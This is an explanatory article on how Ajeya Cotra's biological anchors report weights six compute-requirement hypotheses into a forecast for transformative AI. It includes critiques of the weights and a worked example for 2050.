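# How the biological anchors report weights rival hypotheses into one forecast for transformative AI

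## What is being combined, and why does the forecast need weights?

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report about when artificial intelligence might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford that much. She derived six estimates of the computation from biology, the largest about ten trillion times the smallest. She gave each a probability and combined them instead of choosing one. The resulting forecast has a median of about 2050, meaning that, on her assumptions, the technology has an even chance of arriving by then.

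Cotra was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, among other causes. She told Daniel Filan in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the organisation wanted to know whether there was a believable case for transformative AI arriving within ten to twenty years. If there was, it should spend more on AI risk and could bet on particular institutions and techniques. If transformative AI was more than thirty years away, slower and broader work, such as education, would look better.

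Cotra posted the draft on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*. She wrote in the post that the numbers were still "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media. The draft did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that its median of about 2050 roughly matched what she believed at the time, all things considered.

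### The quantity in dispute

Transformative AI (TAI) means AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra made this more concrete as a tenfold increase in economic growth, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every 25. The definition doesn't specify what the software looks like or whether it resembles a human mind. For the calculation, though, Cotra pictured one trained model, general enough that many copies working across the economy would have this effect.

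Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by running the model on a great many examples. The computation this takes is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The amounts are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the notation below, 1e23 means a 1 followed by 23 zeros. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 1e23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

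Cotra's central unknown, called here the 2020 compute requirement, is the least computation that would train a transformative model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. She assumed that researchers would have the necessary data and a few years to design the training run. Fixing the year separates how hard the task is from how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets bring it within reach. Forecasters can at least extrapolate trends to estimate the speed, but they had no trend for the difficulty because nobody had ever trained a transformative model.

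### Six answers from biology

The human brain is the only known object that can do roughly what a transformative model would have to do. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated its computing power, with a central figure of about 1e15 FLOP per second. The six anchor hypotheses disagree about a separate quantity, the amount of computation it takes to produce a brain or something like one. Each is a claim about which biological quantity best predicts the 2020 compute requirement.

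Three of the hypotheses differ only in effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model must process before it is clear whether a change to the model helped. The effect is clear immediately if the model predicts the next word, but it may take ten minutes if the model plays StarCraft and the game has to end first. In natural selection, the effect of a change is clear only when the animal reproduces or fails to.

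| Anchor hypothesis | What training a transformative model would take | Approximate median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32, raised to allow for less efficient machine learning | 1e28 FLOP |
| Short horizon neural network | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e32 FLOP |
| Genome | A model with the brain's computing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 1e33 FLOP |
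| Medium horizon neural network | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after 17 minutes to about 1.7 weeks | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long horizon neural network | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after about 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1e37 FLOP |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 FLOP |

These medians come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Cotra gave feedback on the summary. Her own report gives 1e31 for the short horizon, 3e33 for the genome and 1e38 for the long horizon. The two sets of figures differ by up to a factor of ten, which matters little here.

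The two extreme estimates each start by multiplying a rate of computation by a length of time. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised this estimate by about three orders of magnitude, partly because existing models needed far more data than a human sees in a lifetime, and by about one more because nobody had produced TAI with smaller amounts of computation. For evolution, she multiplied the roughly 1e16 seconds since the first neurons by 1e25 FLOP per second. The second figure is her guess at the combined output of all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, most of them no larger than a worm's.

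For the neural network hypotheses and the genome hypothesis the calculation has three factors:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a human can in one second. The first factor is about 1e16, ten times the estimate for the brain, because Cotra expected 2020 designs to be somewhat less efficient than nature's. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters. The total is proportional to the middle factor, the effective horizon length, so if feedback arrives a thousand times later and the model is otherwise the same, training takes about a thousand times as much compute. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

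### Thirteen orders of magnitude

The lifetime and evolution medians differ by thirteen orders of magnitude. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, Cotra's optimistic figure for 2020, the lifetime median would have cost $100 billion, which a large government could afford, and the evolution median would have cost a trillion trillion dollars. For comparison, Holden Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, put the cost of training a brain-sized model on tasks that take days to months of thought at about a million trillion dollars, already far more than the world's total wealth.

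The gap in computation corresponds to decades of growth. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given task every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. If all three trends continued at those rates, the largest project would gain one order of magnitude in roughly two and a half years and thirteen in a little over thirty years. Growth takes longer in the model because Cotra capped the trends. Spending on a training run, for instance, cannot exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every trend in the industry and still disagree by a generation or more about the date, if one was sure of the lifetime anchor and the other was sure of the evolution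 anchor.

No experiment available in 2020 could have shown which anchor was right. Testing an anchor directly means doing a training run of the size it implies, and the largest runs at the time were about five orders of magnitude smaller than even the lowest median. The absence of TAI was evidence against very small requirements, but it gave almost no evidence about whether the requirement was 1e32 or 1e37 FLOP.

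Indirect evidence did not help much more, for example in choosing among the three horizon lengths. Any broad task mixes skills that a model can learn from immediate feedback with skills whose value shows only after months, and the effective horizon depends on how much of the training has to go to the slow ones. Cotra tried a simple rule in which a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next timescale (ten times longer), and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 0.8 and about 4.4 years if it is 0.2. Training compute therefore differs by five orders of magnitude depending on a fraction that nobody had measured for a transformative task. Cotra was initially inclined to think that the slow skills would dominate, but ended up very uncertain. She found that differing intuitions on this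 point drove much of the disagreement about dates among the people she consulted.

Picking one anchor and ignoring the rest amounts to giving one hypothesis 100% of the weight and the other five zero. Cotra preferred to spread the weight across hypotheses. She used a hypothesis's weight to mean the subjective probability that the 2020 compute requirement is distributed roughly as that hypothesis predicts. She also read the hypotheses broadly, so if a quite different training method succeeded with an amount of computation typical of the genome hypothesis, the genome hypothesis would count as correct.

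### What a mixture does

A mixture is the sum of several probability distributions, each multiplied by its weight. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 70% to an invented hypothesis A and 30% to an invented hypothesis B. Under A, the requirement lies between 1e28 and 1e32 FLOP, with a 25% chance for each of the four orders of magnitude. Under B, it lies between 1e34 and 1e38 FLOP, spread in the same way.

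The chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 0% = 35%. The chance that 1e36 is enough is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%. The median, the amount with a 50% chance of being enough, is just under 1e31 FLOP.

The mixture averages the probabilities under each hypothesis, not the amounts themselves, so it keeps both humps. With equal weights, averaging the centres of A and B in orders of magnitude would give 1e33. The requirement cannot be exactly 1e33 under either hypothesis, so the mixture gives that amount no probability.

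Cotra's own calculation has the same form with more terms. For any amount of computation *c*,

P(requirement ≤ *c*) = *w*₁P₁(*c*) + *w*₂P₂(*c*) + … + *w*₆P₆(*c*),

where P₁(*c*) is the probability, under the first hypothesis, that *c* is enough, and *w*₁ is the weight on that hypothesis. Her six weights run from 5% to 30% and add up to 90%; the remaining 10% stands for a requirement larger than any of the hypotheses predict. Her curves also overlap far more than A and B do. She told Filan that people had tended to cluster at two extremes, with TAI due any day now or perhaps seventy years off, and that filling in the cases between gave better grounds for a single broad hump.

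### Two kinds of uncertainty

The toy example contains two kinds of uncertainty. The width of each curve shows the uncertainty within a hypothesis. Someone certain that A is right still does not know whether the requirement is 1e28 or 1e32. The weights express the uncertainty between hypotheses, which is about whether A or B is right.

Changing a hypothesis's range and changing the weights can have very different effects on the forecast. Suppose the forecaster decides that A was too narrow and stretches its range to run from 1e26 to 1e34, leaving the weights at 70% and 30%. The median rises by less than one order of magnitude, to about 5e31. If the forecaster instead keeps A's original range and swaps the weights, putting 30% on A and 70% on B, the median rises by more than four orders of magnitude, to just over 1e35, although neither curve has changed. The weights would matter much less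 if A and B were not so far apart.

In the report, uncertainty is large both within anchors and between them. The lifetime curve includes an adjustment factor with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude, while the lowest and highest medians are 13 apart. Cotra told Filan that hardly anyone had objected to the spread within a particular anchor. Critics instead objected to the weights, arguing that the lifetime anchor's computation would be enough or that nothing less than evolution's would. She thought they were right to focus on the weights, and called assigning them the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise".

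Changing the weights is a poor way to correct an error that all the hypotheses share, however. All six depend, directly or indirectly, on the estimate of the brain's computing power, which Cotra considered the most important number to get right. If the true figure were ten times higher, the lifetime median would rise by one order of magnitude and the neural network medians by about two, since a larger model also needs more data. The forecaster would then have to move the curves themselves rather than shift weight between them.

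## How were the weights on the six anchors chosen?

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She first estimated about a 90% chance that the evolution hypothesis, or one requiring less compute, would hold with 2020 methods, and about an 80% chance that the long horizon hypothesis or a less demanding one would. She then argued for a weight on each of the four hypotheses requiring the least compute and got the remaining weights by subtraction.

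| Hypothesis | Weight | Running total | Where the weight comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% | Direct argument |
| Short horizon | 20% | 25% | Direct argument |
| Genome | 10% | 35% | Direct argument |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% | Direct argument |
| Long horizon | 15% | 80% | 80% minus the 65% above |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% | 90% minus 80% |
| Catch-all (more than any anchor predicts) | 10% | 100% | 100% minus 90% |

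Cotra made two cumulative estimates and four direct ones, which together determined all seven weights because the weights have to add up to 100%. She gave no separate argument for giving the long horizon 15% or evolution 10%.

The 80% in the running total is a sum of weights, not the chance that the long horizon's median amount of compute would be enough. That median is about 1e38 FLOP in Cotra's report, and half of the long horizon curve lies above it. Even if the curves for the hypotheses that need less compute all lay entirely below 1e38 FLOP, the mixture's chance of that amount being enough would be less than 77.5%. Those hypotheses would contribute 65%, the lower half of the long horizon curve 7.5%, and the evolution curve less than 5%, because its median is a thousand times higher.

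### The long horizon as the default

Cotra gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor, or one that needs less compute, would work, mostly because she thought natural selection was an inefficient way to search for intelligence. She considered 75% defensible too. Anyone who preferred 75% would also have to lower the 80% chance given to the long-horizon anchor or one that needs less compute, because the evolution figure already includes those anchors and so can't be smaller.

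The 80% takes more explaining. Cotra called the long horizon hypothesis a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. It is roughly what a forecaster gets by scaling up the methods of 2020 to a model about ten times as powerful as the brain and assuming that nobody finds a clever way to save computation. She listed four further assumptions:

- The model resembles existing neural networks, which perform about 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input.
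- The model has to learn how to learn, and it takes months or years of experience to tell whether a change has made it better at this.
- The amount of training data grows with the number of parameters about as it does for existing models, in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8.
- Researchers have no shortcut for teaching the slow skills.

These assumptions are enough for a rough calculation. A model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have about 3e14 parameters. Cotra's scaling formula, 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8, then gives about 6.5e14 data points. If each data point takes one subjective year, or about 3e7 seconds, the total is

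1e16 × 3e7 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e38 FLOP,

which is close to the median of 1e38. In the 2022 update to her timelines, Cotra accepted newer evidence that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, so the third assumption did not last long in its original form.

The second assumption matters most for the weights, because the short and medium horizon hypotheses both depend on getting around it. Cotra reasoned that a single model could speed up economic growth tenfold only if it took over a wide range of jobs or did the hardest parts of science and engineering. In either case, it would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model slightly after each batch of examples and is far less efficient than human learning. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that would take a human about 3,000 years to read,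 and GPT-3 was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language.

Cotra doubted that researchers would hand-write a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's, and expected them to use meta-learning, which means training a model until it develops its own procedure for learning new things. Natural selection probably shaped the human procedure over many generations, each lasting months or years. If training has to produce a similar procedure, the simplest guess is that each round of feedback takes about as long as one generation.

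An obvious objection was that meta-learning had achieved little by 2020. Cotra replied that nobody had paid for a fair test. Her example was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a human. A person typically needs several hours of play to get good at one, and Cotra assumed an effective horizon of one hour. She guessed that the task would need a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with at least 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. By her formula, training would take about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at her optimistic price for 2020. Unsurprisingly, no company spent that much on a model that learns video games. Cotra's reply answers the objection but gives no positive evidence that meta-learning works at scale.

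Cotra saw two ways the default could be too low. Gradient descent might be unable to find a transformative model, for instance because it always gets stuck on some inferior solution. Or the model might need to be many orders of magnitude larger than the brain, or need far more experience than she assumed. She thought both were possible but saw no strong reason to be confident in either. Simple training methods had already produced many useful abilities, including language modelling. Her framework also implied that the models of 2020 should be well below mice in ability and only somewhat above bees, and she did not think this was obviously false.

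This is a fair case for putting more than half of the probability on the default or something that needs less compute, but it doesn't justify 80% in particular. Cotra wrote that she could see how someone might put it closer to one third, although not much lower. That is a large concession, because the four weights she argued for directly add up to 65%, which is more than one third. If a forecaster accepted one third, kept the 90%, and proportionally scaled down the long horizon and everything that needs less compute, the medium horizon would fall from 30% to 12.5% and evolution would rise from 10% to almost 57%.

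### Short and medium horizons

Cotra thought the division of the 90% among the hypotheses was more debatable than the 90% itself, and wrote that it depended on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person. An early commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* called it the best thing written on the subject, but thought the whole distribution of required computation should be shifted substantially toward lower values.

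Half of the total weight is on the short and medium horizon hypotheses. To accept either hypothesis, a forecaster has to give up one of the default assumptions and believe that a model can have a transformative impact without being able to plan over long periods, or that researchers can train it to plan well enough without giving it much direct experience of long tasks.

Cotra described several ways to do the second. Human overseers could reward actions that they expect to help much later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Researchers could also break a long decision into short steps of reasoning, train a model on those steps, chain many steps together, and then train the model to produce the chain's result directly. In some subjects, a model might learn a long task by training on short ones. For example, a large enough model trained on sums of increasing length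 would probably learn the rules of arithmetic and could then do much longer sums.

Long tasks could also be necessary but rare. Suppose 99.9% of a model's training examples give feedback after one step and the other 0.1% give it after 10,000 steps. The average is only about 11 steps. Cotra thought something like this might have happened with OpenAI's player for the video game Dota. A game takes about 20 minutes, but the program played well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, largely because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. She was cautious about the comparison because it is hard to tell what share of a model's capacity goes to each skill.

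She gave the short horizon hypothesis 20%. Besides the possible shortcuts, she cited several researchers who thought it plausible that most of the training compute would go to learning to predict what happens next, and that the model would then need only a little further training for everything else.

Cotra also thought that models trained with short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, at least 5% of the valuable work that people did in 2020. Her examples included customer service, routine programming and repetitive factory work. This gives only limited support for the 20% weight, because work that divides into short, repetitive pieces is the easiest for these models to automate, and automating 5% of labour would raise growth by much less than tenfold.

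Cotra called the medium horizon hypothesis the most likely of the six and gave it the largest weight, 30%. She expected a model trained on tasks lasting hours or days to be able to do substantially more important work than one trained on tasks lasting seconds or minutes. She also thought the shortcuts were more likely to help a moderate amount than a very large amount. If the default horizon is about four months, or 1e7 seconds, cutting it by two or three orders of magnitude gives about 3 to 28 hours, which is in the medium range. Reaching 10 to 100 seconds, in the short range, would take five or six.

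A forecaster who assumes that slow skills account for most of the training compute can also end up in the medium range. If 1% of the data has to consist of tasks that last a year, those tasks alone raise the average to about three and a half days per data point. If the share is 10%, the average is more than a month, which falls in the long range. A middle weight therefore seems a reasonable response to ignorance about that share, although this argument gives no reason to choose 30% over, say, 25% or 40%.

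These two weights are supposed to apply to the algorithms of 2020, but Cotra expected that researchers would need a lot of infrastructure and know-how to exploit the shortcuts fully. She thought it more plausible that they could bring horizons down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time. If she was right, the combined 50% may be too high for 2020 and too low for later decades.

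### Genome and lifetime

The genome hypothesis assumes the same long feedback as the default view, but far less for the model to learn from it. The human genome holds about 7.5e8 bytes, and the default model has about 400,000 times as many parameters.

Cotra considered two readings of the hypothesis. The first is that researchers could design a model with as few parameters as the genome has bytes and as much computing power as a brain. She was quite sceptical of this because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per time step, compared with 1 to 100 in existing networks. Models with few parameters also need less data, so researchers would probably already be building them if it were easy. She told Filan that similar attempts she found, such as automated searches for better network designs, did not seem to have worked very well.

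The second reading uses the genome only as a guide to how much slow experience an ordinary network needs. If evolution's solution fits in the genome's 7.5e8 bytes, perhaps only that much has to be learned over years, and the rest can come from faster feedback. Cotra found this more plausible, though she saw no special reason to prefer it to other ways of estimating what share of the learning must be slow.

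Cotra's main evidence against both readings came from the video game example. If the training needs only one hour-long example per byte of genome, the cost drops from $200 million to between $2 million and $3 million. Researchers could afford that in 2020, but attempts at meta-learning had not produced such a model. That failure counts against the genome hypothesis much more than against the long horizon hypothesis, because the test that would have confirmed the genome hypothesis was about eighty times cheaper. Cotra gave the genome hypothesis a weight of 10%.

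The report gives the lifetime hypothesis only 5% of the weight. The hypothesis assumes that a machine could learn a transformative task with roughly a thousand times the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, or not much more. Existing systems were evidence against this. If one lifetime is a human's first 32 years, GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes of experience, OpenAI's Dota player on about 200, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, on about 10,000, and none of them was close to transformative.

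Cotra could imagine two ways for the hypothesis to be true. First, a model much smaller than the brain might be enough, perhaps one running on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, if it also got feedback within seconds. Such a model would be far more efficient than the brain, whereas human technology in other fields usually compares poorly with nature's. Second, researchers might within a few years build a large model that learns as efficiently as a baby, possibly by programming in some of the knowledge babies are born with, such as a basic sense of how objects behave. She knew of no plausible path to that.

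She told Filan that supporters of the hypothesis had given her reasons why learning to be a human might differ from learning a single task. For instance, the model might learn the basics quickly from well-ordered experiences and then direct its own learning. These arguments did not persuade her, but she gave some weight to the judgement of the people who made them.

### The two remainders

The four direct weights add up to 65%, which leaves 15% for the long horizon. The long horizon was Cotra's default, but it gets half the weight of the medium horizon because she used it as a cautious starting point and thought at least one of its assumptions was probably too pessimistic. If the long horizon or a hypothesis that needs less compute is right, her weights imply an 81% chance (65 divided by 80) that it is one of the hypotheses that need less compute.

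The long horizon weight is a remainder, so it changes when the other four do. If Cotra had given the medium horizon 35%, the long horizon would have dropped to 10% without any new argument against it. Evolution's weight depends on the gap between the two cumulative estimates. If the lower estimate had been 85% instead of 80%, evolution's weight would have halved.

Cotra said she had spent less time on the evolution hypothesis than on any other. It applies if the default assumptions are too optimistic, for example because the model has to be much larger than the brain or needs feedback over periods much longer than a year. She believed that researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations, and that this was a reason to move the curve to the left. She left it where it was, partly for simplicity and partly to compensate for computation she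 might have missed, such as any that took place before true neurons evolved. Moving it by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long horizon curve, which she thought would be strange for a hypothesis in which training is less efficient.

In the interview with Filan, Cotra described the process a little differently. She said she first weighted every anchor equally, found that the median was fairly similar to her final one, and then changed the weights where she had a reason to. Dividing the 90% equally would give each hypothesis 15%. Her final weights are ten percentage points lower than that for lifetime and five lower each for genome and evolution. They are fifteen points higher for the medium horizon, five higher for the short horizon, and the same for the long horizon. Most of the difference therefore comes from her opinions that the lifetime hypothesis is unlikely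 and that the medium horizon is the best guess.

### Removing amounts that companies could already afford

Before assigning weights, Cotra adjusted the curves. Some of them, especially the lifetime curve, gave a noticeable probability to amounts of computation that companies could easily have bought by 2020. She argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, or at least models with a massive economic impact. She called this an "efficient markets" argument, meaning that investors rarely pass up a very large profit that is cheap to obtain.

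AlphaStar was her reference point. Its training run used about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra set the probability of any requirement below that amount to about zero. Above 1e27 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 billion at her optimistic price, she assumed that the argument had no force. In between, she let its strength fade evenly with each order of magnitude, so the fraction of the original probability that she kept at an amount *c* was

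(log₁₀ *c* − 23) / 4.

The truncation kept a quarter of the probability at 1e24 FLOP, half at 1e25 and three quarters at 1e26. It removed about 30% of the lifetime curve, about 10% of the short horizon curve and less than 5% of each of the others. Cotra then scaled each curve up to total 100% again.

Scaling a curve back up hides the fact that its hypothesis has made a partly failed prediction. A hypothesis that gave 30% of its probability to cases that now look ruled out should lose credibility to a hypothesis that gave them almost none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, says by how much. Each new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the share of the curve that survives:

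new weight of hypothesis *i* = *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₇*s*₇),

where *w*ᵢ is the old weight and *s*ᵢ is the surviving share. The share is 0.7 for the lifetime hypothesis, 0.9 for the short horizon and close to 1 for the rest, including the catch-all. Changing both the curve and the weight does not count the evidence twice, since a full update requires both.

Cotra wrote that she would take the lost probability into account when choosing the weights, but she did not apply this formula. She later cited "almost a factor of ~2 update" against the lifetime hypothesis. A 30% loss only multiplies the weight by 0.7 before the total is scaled back to 100%, and a factor of two would require the curve to lose half of its probability.

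Suppose the lifetime hypothesis had started at 10%, the short horizon at 20% and everything else at 70%. The exact rule would reduce the lifetime hypothesis to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18 + 0.70), or about 7.4%. Halving its weight and renormalising would instead give about 5.4%. This difference of two percentage points is small compared with the uncertainty in the other judgements, but it is large relative to a weight of 5%, and the lifetime hypothesis is the one that matters most for very early dates.

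Cotra did not state what weights she would have chosen before the update, so readers can't check whether the lifetime hypothesis's 5% includes the right correction. Given her final weights, the exact rule implies that the hypothesis began at about 7%, and halving implies about 9%. The same market argument also appears among her general reasons for doubting the hypothesis, so she may have counted some of it twice. She did not mention the 10% loss when she explained the short horizon's weight, though by the exact rule it should lower that weight by about one percentage point.

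Cotra told Filan that many people who expected transformative AI within about five years objected to the market argument, because they thought she had too much faith in markets and was effectively ruling out their view in advance. She partly agreed, but said the adjustment was gradual. She found it hard to believe that a transformative model could cost $1 million to train without anyone having trained one, but at $30 billion she was indifferent. She guessed that if she had made only a minimal version of the market assumption and expected sudden progress, her forecast would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten.

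The argument is convincing for the lowest compute requirements, but it doesn't justify setting the probability below 1e23 FLOP to zero. AlphaStar's training run alone is weak evidence about whether 1e23 FLOP could be enough, because DeepMind trained the model only to play StarCraft. The inference depends on companies knowing how to design the right training run. But the 2020 compute requirement assumes data and design time that companies may not have had, so the true requirement could have been below 1e23 FLOP without anyone having met it by 2020. A small probability would have reflected this better than zero.

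### A discrepancy in the published weights

Epoch AI's 2022 summary gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long horizon, while Cotra's report gives 20% to the short horizon and 15% to the long horizon. The other weights are the same, and the three neural network hypotheses add up to 65% in both.

The figures in Cotra's report are unlikely to be a slip, because they match her running totals. She wrote that the three hypotheses requiring the least compute together had about 35%, which is 5 + 20 + 10, whereas Epoch AI's figures would total 30%. Epoch AI may have worked from another version of the model, since its medians for the two swapped hypotheses also differ from Cotra's. The swap moves five percentage points of probability by about five orders of magnitude of compute on Epoch AI's medians, or seven on Cotra's, so a calculation using Epoch AI's weights will give somewhat later dates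 than one using Cotra's.

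## How does the mixture become a probability for each year?

The weighted mixture applies only to 2020 methods. To get dates, Cotra combined it with estimates, for each year, of how much compute a project could afford and how far better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. The result is the probability that a project could afford to train a transformative model by each year. Cotra told Filan that she used affordability as a proxy for when TAI would arrive.

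### The formula

For any year *t*, the calculation is

P(*t*) = Σₕ *w*ₕ × *F*ₕ(log₁₀ *C*(*t*) + *A*ₕ(*t*)),

where Σₕ means adding up the results for the six anchor hypotheses. The other symbols are:

- *w*ₕ is the weight on hypothesis *h*, for example 30% for the medium horizon.
- *F*ₕ is the cumulative curve for that hypothesis. For any power of ten *x*, *F*ₕ(*x*) is the probability, if *h* is right, that 10ˣ FLOP would have been enough in 2020.
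- *C*(*t*) is affordable compute, which is the money the largest project would spend on a training run in year *t* multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. The formula takes its logarithm because the curves run over orders of magnitude.
- *A*ₕ(*t*) is the number of orders of magnitude that better algorithms have saved by year *t* under hypothesis *h*.

The savings can be added to affordable compute because needing a hundred times less computation helps a project exactly as much as being able to buy a hundred times more. The sum in the brackets is the base-10 logarithm of the project's effective compute, which is the amount of computation it would need to achieve the same result with 2020 algorithms.

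P(*t*) is a cumulative distribution, so it gives the chance that the event has happened by year *t*. Subtracting the previous year's value gives the chance that it happens in year *t* itself. The formula uses the same weights every year, although Cotra expected short horizons to become more plausible over time. The sum omits the 10% catch-all because Cotra assumed that it adds nothing this century.

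### The inputs

Cotra published a template spreadsheet so readers could enter their own numbers. Epoch AI explains that her projections start in 2025 because she expected spending to rise very quickly until then and more slowly afterwards.

| Input | Change after 2025 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, 4e17 in 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1e24 |
| Spending on the largest training run, $1 billion in 2025 | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest country's GDP, which grows 3% a year |
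| Requirement under lifetime | Halves every 3.5 years | 2 OOM saved |
| Requirement under short horizon | Halves every 3 years | 2 OOM saved |
| Requirement under genome | Halves every 3 years | 3 OOM saved |
| Requirement under medium horizon | Halves every 2 years | 3 OOM saved |
| Requirement under long horizon | Halves every 2 years | 4 OOM saved |
| Requirement under evolution | Halves every 2 years | 5 OOM saved |

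With these inputs, affordable compute in 2025 is 4e26 FLOP. The limit on spending matters most for the middle of the century. If spending doubled every two years without slowing, it would reach 1% of American GDP in about 2042 and could then grow only as fast as the economy. Until then, rising spending and cheaper chips together multiply affordable compute by ten every four years, or slightly less. After that, a tenfold increase takes about seven and a half years and comes almost entirely from cheaper chips.

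### A separate pace for each anchor

The spreadsheet has a column for algorithmic progress under each hypothesis, with its own halving time and limit. These differ because Cotra expects further progress to be more difficult, and to have less room, when the required computation is already very low, as under the lifetime hypothesis. Hadshar quotes this reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute.

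Each curve therefore shifts towards lower requirements at its own rate, and the report takes the weighted sum afterwards. Combining the curves first and then shifting the whole mixture would give a different answer. The lifetime and evolution medians are thirteen orders of magnitude apart in 2020 but only ten apart once both have reached their limits, so algorithmic progress narrows the mixture as well as shifting it.

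The gap between two hypotheses can also nearly close over time. In 2020 the genome median is a tenth of the medium horizon median. By 2045 the inputs above reduce the genome requirement by a factor of 100 and the medium horizon requirement by a factor of 1,000, which makes the two about equal.

The truncation at 1e23 FLOP applies only to 2020 algorithms. Cotra noted that the distributions for later years might include requirements below that.

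The separate settings address one objection to the evolution anchor, that its cost might not fall as fast as the cost of the neural network anchors. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Cotra's spreadsheet already allows for different rates. The commenter added that the evolution anchor is so far out of reach that its rate hardly matters except in very long forecasts. The worked example below supports this for 2050.

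It is hard to have much confidence in the particular rates, because Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model, as she wrote in a passage that Hadshar quotes. The reason for assuming less room for algorithmic progress under hypotheses that require less compute is sensible, but it doesn't determine whether the limit on that progress should be two orders of magnitude or three.

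### The year 2050, worked through

The following calculation is a simplified illustration of Cotra's model. It replaces each of her curves with a bell curve in log FLOP, assumes every trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit, and counts algorithmic savings from 2025.

The price of computation halves ten times between 2025 and 2050, so a dollar buys 4e17 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 4.1e20 FLOP. Spending has reached its limit. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, and 30 years of growth at 3% bring it to about $51 trillion, of which 1% is $510 billion. Affordable compute is then

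*C*(2050) = 5.1e11 × 4.1e20 ≈ 2.1e32 FLOP,

and its logarithm is about 32.3.

A standard deviation of four orders of magnitude for the bell curves fits the truncation Cotra reported fairly well. With that width, her truncation rule would remove about 32% of the lifetime curve and 7% of the short horizon curve, compared with the 30% and 10% she reported, which are also approximate. The genome curve should be narrower than the others, but giving it a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude changes the total by less than half a percentage point.

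Take the medium horizon as an example. Its requirement halves every two years, which would save 3.8 orders of magnitude in 25 years, but savings are capped at 3. Effective compute is therefore 32.3 + 3.0 = 35.3 as a power of ten. The median requirement is 3e34 FLOP, or 34.5 as a power of ten, so effective compute is 0.8 orders of magnitude, or 0.2 standard deviations, above the median. A bell curve has 58% of its probability below that point. Multiplying by the 30% weight gives 17.4 percentage points.

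| Hypothesis | Weight | Median in 2020 (power of ten) | OOM saved by 2050 | Effective compute (power of ten) | Chance that it is enough | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 28.0 | 2.0 | 34.3 | 94% | 4.7 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 31.0 | 2.0 | 34.3 | 80% | 15.9 |
| Genome | 10% | 33.5 | 2.5 | 34.8 | 63% | 6.3 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 34.5 | 3.0 | 35.3 | 58% | 17.4 |
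| Long horizon | 15% | 38.0 | 3.8 | 36.1 | 32% | 4.8 |
| Evolution | 10% | 41.0 | 3.8 | 36.1 | 11% | 1.1 |
| Total | 90% | | | | | 50.2 |

The total is about 50%, three points above the report's 47%. The same method gives 76% for 2100, compared with the published 78%. For 2030 it gives 11%, compared with the published 8%, partly because the bell curves still include the very low requirements that Cotra removed. Truncating the curves by her rule lowers the 2030 figure to about 9%. These results are close enough to the report's to make the illustration reliable for rough questions about what drives the forecast, but not for differences of two or three points.

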